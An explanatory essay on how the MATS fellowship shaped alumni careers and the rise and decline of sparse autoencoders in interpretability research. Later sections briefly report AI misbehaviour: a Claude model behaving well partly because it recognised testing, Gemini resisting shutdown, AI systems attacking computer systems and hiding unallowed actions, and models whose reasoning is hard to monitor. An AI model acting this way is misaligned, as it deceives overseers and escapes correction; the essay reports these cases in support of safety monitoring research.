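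The closest evidence so far on what the fellowship changed comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said that organisations have plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. If an organisation has room for two newcomers, it will hire two with or without a fellowship, and the programme mostly affects who gets the jobs.

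But the interviews also give a reason to think the effect is larger. Employers are afraid of hiring the wrong person because supervisors have so little time. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from someone whose standards they know. A reference from a fellowship mentor could therefore lead a lab to fill a job it would otherwise have left empty. In that case, the fellowship would help employers by identifying good people, even if it taught those people nothing.

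Some employers doubted that three months was long enough to tell an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials to see four or five times as many candidates. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and didn't ask whether particular alumni were replaceable. MATS also has an interest in the answer because it supplies candidates and references.

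### What alumni say, and who was already on the way

Many alumni believe MATS got them their job. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that the skills and workshop paper from the programme "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". Of the 72 respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise.

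MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. This is less impressive than it looks, because "possibly" is a very low bar and MATS doesn't say how many people chose it. Only 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

Even honest alumni can't know what would have happened to them without the fellowship. A fellow who gets a job after writing an SAE paper knows that the paper came up in the interview, but doesn't know whether they would have written a similar one with a grant and another supervisor. Someone who was about to succeed anyway may credit the fellowship because it came just before the job.

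One answer in the 2024 survey is weak evidence on whether fellows would have entered alignment research without MATS. In it, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people might also work for free because they expect the programme to change their career.

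A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked or might work on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of the funder's grantmakers, 82 named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours and six named MATS. This fits the idea that people join fellowships after they have decided to work on AI safety. But MATS was less than two years old at the time, and the funder found many respondents through other programmes it was paying for. The survey was also too early to cover most SAE fellows.

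The two views are easier to reconcile for individual fellows. Even without Nanda's stream, Conmy and Engels would probably have been strong candidates for a lab. The stream's effect is probably larger for fellows who had hardly done any interpretability before.

One alumnus, however, thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their previous machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Weaker engineering skills could count against someone who wants to work at a lab.

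A count of former fellows would miss some of the programme's effects. Marius Hobbhahn, who did MATS in early 2023, says in the same essay that Apollo Research, the organisation he runs, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If he is right, MATS also helped build Goodfire's research team, through the three researchers who moved there from Apollo and aren't known to have been fellows. But he also credits personal grants, encouragement from others and Apollo's first donors, and he had been doing safety research on a grant before MATS. Several of these may have been necessary, in which case Hobbhahn could say the same of each one.

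### The worry about capabilities work

So far, a job at a lab has counted as a success. Some critics worry that fellowships also supply people for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and so bring the dangers of AI closer.

In May 2023, MATS replied that most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway. The median fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly where people already cared about AI risk, and paid much less than industry internships, partly to discourage applicants who only wanted a career in AI. It also estimated that one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve.

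The first reply is reasonable, but if fellows would have worked in AI regardless, MATS can't take credit for their being in the industry any more than it can be blamed for it. Its benefit then depends on how many of them it moved into safety or helped to do better work there.

Only one respondent to the 2024 survey worked on capabilities. MATS later learned of two more from the same cohorts, which would bring the total to three of 74, or 4.1%. According to MATS, two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The third was at an incubator and described the work as helping startups that improve AI safety, so the capabilities label doesn't always fit.

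In the discussion under the capacity-building essay, someone writing for MATS said that its newer career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, compared with 35 to one in the 2024 survey. If the 75% of alumni whom MATS now counts in the field are the ones in safety jobs, about 9% of all alumni work on capabilities. This is about twice Clay's 4.5% for nine programmes, which is plausible because more MATS fellows have the technical skills for such jobs.

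The same person thought that one new safety researcher could offset as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten was also a reasonable guess. By either estimate, eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher is a very good result. Even if the two kinds of researcher had equal and opposite effects, the net effect of MATS would be clearly positive.

This holds only if the safety researchers owe their careers to MATS, which brings back the counterfactual problem. Suppose one in ten of them does, while the capabilities researcher would never have joined a lab without the programme. MATS would then have added 0.8 safety researchers for each person it added to capabilities. It would still do more good than harm if one safety researcher offsets five or ten capabilities researchers, but not if one offsets only one.

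Other critics don't accept the way MATS sorts the jobs. One commenter on the essay distrusts any programme that mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that standard, an SAE alumnus on Anthropic's interpretability team could count against MATS in the ratio. The essay's author replies that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that these programmes can hardly speed it up. This seems right for interpretability, because the teams are small and a few dozen hires would add little to a frontier lab's total staff.

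## Whether sparse autoencoders stayed in use after the hiring

In 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a major project for the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind stopped prioritizing SAE research in 2025, and by the end of 2026 SAEs were one tool among several at Anthropic. Goodfire, which had built its first products on SAEs, was arguing for studying neurons directly. Most of the alumni whose later work is public had also changed methods, and two of them had produced some of the main evidence against SAEs.

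### What the hires could have added

Both labs had their own SAE programmes, so alumni could at most have improved them. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced the gated SAE. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Arthur Conmy is the only known former fellow among them.

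Anthropic had already published its own SAE results when it hired Hoagy Cunningham, who could add experience such as training SAEs on the residual stream. The reference list in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* names Cunningham as one of 27 co-authors on Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing paper. Circuit tracing relies on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, so Cunningham seems to have stayed with this family of methods for some time. But the list also includes Callum McDougall, who spent only about six months at Anthropic, so it may credit people for earlier work and is weak evidence of what anyone was doing in 2025.

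### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests because people outside interpretability would care about it and SAEs might have an advantage. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into ignoring its safety training.

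The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

A high score means "harmful". The SAE version computes its score from the feature activations c instead of x, and can use only k features. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team expected a probe that used a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests.

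They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and kept 3,850 examples from other datasets for the harder test. The training examples used four jailbreaks, and the harder test used two new ones. The team also added instructions that make an alarming text harmless, which a probe that only detects alarming words would get wrong. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a harmful request contains, and a prompt in the harder test might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals.

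The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to outperform the linear probe. The SAEs had learned from ordinary text rather than conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

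Another experiment helps explain why. An activation vector is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error, x = x̂ + e, so the probe's score also has two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

If a harmful request scores 3, with 1 from the reconstruction and 2 from the error, the reconstruction alone misses most of the signal. The team's linear probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples when trained on the reconstructions than when trained on the original activations. The SAEs were therefore losing information about harmful intent, and choosing better among their features couldn't have fully fixed this.

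The team couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn a concept that the model has. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, and the linear probe may instead combine many smaller ones. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. Removing those differences improved the data for every probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could also uncover such problems.

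Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have made them change direction, but they also considered other groups' poor results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The successes they knew of mostly involved unusual tasks or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). They decided to give basic SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to help researchers debug strange behaviour, and they welcomed Matryoshka SAEs, largely the work of MATS alumni, as a recent sign of progress.

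The fellows' own paper on SAE probes was part of this case, but two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also wrote the March post, so the paper wasn't independent of Google DeepMind. The two projects used different tasks and data, so having both still strengthens the evidence, but less than a result from unconnected researchers would.

A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, later tested SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features and checked which features the SAEs recovered. According to the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. This supports the fellows' earlier finding that good reconstruction is a poor guide to good features.

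### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change in the aims of Nanda's team. The team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and now wanted to work on problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence. It recommends that researchers start with such a problem and choose a "proxy task", a way to measure progress on today's models. They should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop a new method only when these fail.

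The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), which Nanda also used in a talk, comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in the company's tests, but partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues had expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier, but SAEs did no better than the simple vector. They thought it unlikely that the vector had caused the bad behaviour by containing some misalignment of its own.

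In another case, Google DeepMind's Gemini resisted being shut down during a maths task. The team investigated by reading its written reasoning, which didn't require access to the model's activations. The reasoning seemed to show confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. After the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team criticizes how it studied SAEs more than the method itself. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of any activation. It had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but didn't know what lower error made possible. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as whether a model represents knowing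 facts about a person, and that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset and use a simpler method.

The team mentions one counterexample, a study in which SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal information, though the SAE did worse than the alternative when the data were only in English. Google DeepMind also kept supplying SAEs to other researchers. Three weeks after the post, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its first large set of open SAEs.

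### Objections to the change

The best-known objections were about scientific ambition. One commenter argued that asking how research will be useful within ten years discourages important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. In an appendix, the team had agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. David Bau, who had given feedback on a draft, wrote a response called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

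Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, replied four days after the post with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao thinks full understanding is still a reasonable goal because knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. As evidence, Gao cites progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately describe what a model does. A third response, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, agrees with the pragmatic side that methods need testing against real behaviour, but argues that each side misses something.

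A more practical objection was that today's models may be poor substitutes for future ones. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, but a more capable model might notice this trick, so success today could be misleading. The commenter preferred to train models to have the traits that researchers expect in future systems. Another commenter thought this could work for testing one specific trait, but doubted that exploring such a model would lead to discoveries that apply elsewhere.

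These objections are weak defences of SAEs. Someone who wants to understand a model completely can still think SAEs are the wrong method, especially since larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic made a similar change a year after Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that over the past year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now prioritizes detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

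One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team has helped investigate such incidents, and this often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

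Lindsey wants better monitoring that examines activations directly. SAEs can do this, but so can probes and several newer methods, so the change gives the team less reason to favour SAEs. They are still useful for finding unexpected causes, a kind of discovery that Google DeepMind also thought they were good at.

In an example from Anthropic's November 2025 research notes, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They analysed the model with features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can describe several layers at once, and found that one refusal feature was reducing the model's attention to the correct answer. Turning this feature down raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence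 that it was an important part of the cause.

Using SAEs this way becomes difficult with long conversations. If a reply has 500 tokens and an SAE activates 50 features on each, a researcher has 25,000 activations to examine, and many are of little interest for safety because they describe grammar or particular words. The turn-averaged SAEs in Anthropic's June 2026 notes, from the company's own fellowship, were an attempt to solve this. An SAE trained on the average of the whole reply gives only 50 activations.

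In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE found features for wrong answers to number puzzles. The turn-averaged SAE still produced better features on turns 150 times longer than the average in its training data.

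Anthropic's researchers had also used SAE features when they studied Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but still found it awkward to study whole transcripts this way. SAEs had remained in use, though other methods now gave more readable results.

### Goodfire's alternatives to SAEs

Goodfire was still using SAEs in February 2026, when its platform could train them and its engineers used one to steer Kimi K2. Its researchers were also developing methods that avoid some of the problems with SAEs.

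Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, instead of the activations that a particular text produces. It represents each weight matrix W as a sum of simpler pieces:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces, with the aim that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. Suppose one piece helps with French verbs and another with closing brackets. On a French sentence without brackets, a researcher should be able to remove the second piece without changing the output. With an SAE, the researcher can see that a "French" feature is active, whereas parameter decomposition aims to identify the weights that process French. The pieces are meant to add up to the original weights, so they leave no large unexplained remainder like an SAE's error. But training requires checking many combinations of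 removed pieces.

Goodfire's 2026 work on the geometry of representations is about the shapes that many activations form together. An SAE describes each activation with separate directions, which can hide such a shape. Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven points on a circle. An SAE could give each day its own feature and reconstruct every point well, but the list of seven features wouldn't show that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday. Someone who studies the whole circle can see the order, and could try to steer the model from one day to the next by moving an activation along the circle.

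In autumn 2026, Goodfire also argued for a return to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects that researchers who use SAEs study a second model in place of the original. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, a rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the median neuron. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, were more encouraging. With each neuron's positive and negative activity judged separately, about 90% of these halves had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. These figures depend on how broadly a job is defined and whether weak activity counts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 result.

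Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for an alternative to SAEs in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Some of them had a lot of experience with SAEs. Curt Tigges had worked at Decode Research, which maintains SAE software, and Tom McGrath had co-written Goodfire's first post on steering Llama 3 with SAEs.

Two weeks later, an Anthropic fellow and a co-author at the company published their own defence of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but unlike an SAE or a probe, they need no extra training. If these results hold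 for other models, newcomers will have less reason to learn to train SAEs.

### What alumni worked on next

Subhash Kantamneni is one of the clearest examples of an SAE alumnus who changed methods. Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the fellowship paper that compared SAE probes with simpler ones. By May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic, so at least three SAE alumni, including Cunningham and Engels, are confirmed on the labs' papers.

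There, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation vector, and another copy rebuilds the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The description needs no separate labelling, unlike an SAE's features.

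The descriptions could still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't check whether they are true. The team therefore compared its findings with those from other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Lindsey's team now wants to monitor this kind of hidden reasoning. Kantamneni helped build a tool for doing so about a year after publishing evidence against SAE probes.

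Kola Ayonrinde, who wrote an SAE paper as a MATS fellow in 2024, also moved to a different method during a second fellowship. In Anthropic's October 2026 notes, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian records how small changes to one set of numbers affect another. The original lens averages Jacobians from many places in a text, but some of these are very noisy. Ayonrinde grouped similar activations, calculated a Jacobian for each group and learned how much weight to give each one, which mostly meant discarding the bad groups. The improved lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

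The table follows six alumni through their public work.

| Alumnus | SAE research as a fellow | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | SAEs on small open models, 2023 | SAEs and circuit tracing at Anthropic, 2024–25 |
| Josh Engels | SAE probes against simpler methods, 2025 | Probes for Gemini at Google DeepMind, 2026 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Same paper as Engels | Natural language autoencoders at Anthropic, 2026 |
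| Kola Ayonrinde | SAE paper at MATS, 2024 | Jacobian lens in Anthropic's fellowship, 2026 |
| Adam Karvonen | SAE tests at MATS, 2024 | Activation oracles, from a second MATS stream |
| David Chanin | Feature absorption at LASR Labs, 2024 | SAE tools and tests, 2026 |

Four of the six researchers moved to other methods. Cunningham stayed with SAEs and related methods at least into 2025, and Chanin was still trying to improve SAEs in 2026. The table includes only people with several public papers, so it leaves out anyone who stopped publishing, including people who couldn't find work after their SAE project.

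### An ageing method or a transferable skill

A fellow who learned only how to train and label SAEs would have found that skill less valuable by the end of 2025. By then, Google DeepMind was telling researchers to try simpler methods first, and by 2026 an AI agent could improve an SAE overnight.

But a good SAE project also taught fellows to test their own claims. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they tried harder to find a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, and said the experience taught them how important strong comparisons are. That lesson also applies to probes, activation oracles and any other method, and is close to what Google DeepMind's team asked of researchers later that year.

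In that December post, the team wrote that the skills of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. The team was judging its own people, but the alumni's later work supports the claim. It is harder to tell how much of their skill came from the fellowship, especially for Engels, who was already well published before it.

Comparing SAE alumni with former fellows who hadn't specialised in SAEs makes it easier to judge how much the method mattered. Conmy and Bilal Chughtai worked with Engels on the 2026 paper about probes for Gemini, although their fellowships had focused on other kinds of interpretability, so experience with SAEs was evidently not necessary for that work. If SAE alumni and other fellows from the same stream end up doing the same research, they are more likely to have general research skill or a mentor in common than knowledge of one method.

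Alumni also brought criticism of SAEs with them. Engels had helped show the limits of SAE probes before co-writing the pragmatic vision. Chughtai, who isn't an SAE alumnus, was one of two corresponding authors on the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which Google DeepMind's March 2025 post cites for a list of SAE flaws. Fellows had also shown that features can have unexpected exceptions and that larger SAEs don't converge on one true set of concepts. If former fellows influenced Google DeepMind's use of SAEs, the public evidence suggests that they gave it more reasons to use SAEs selectively than to adopt them.
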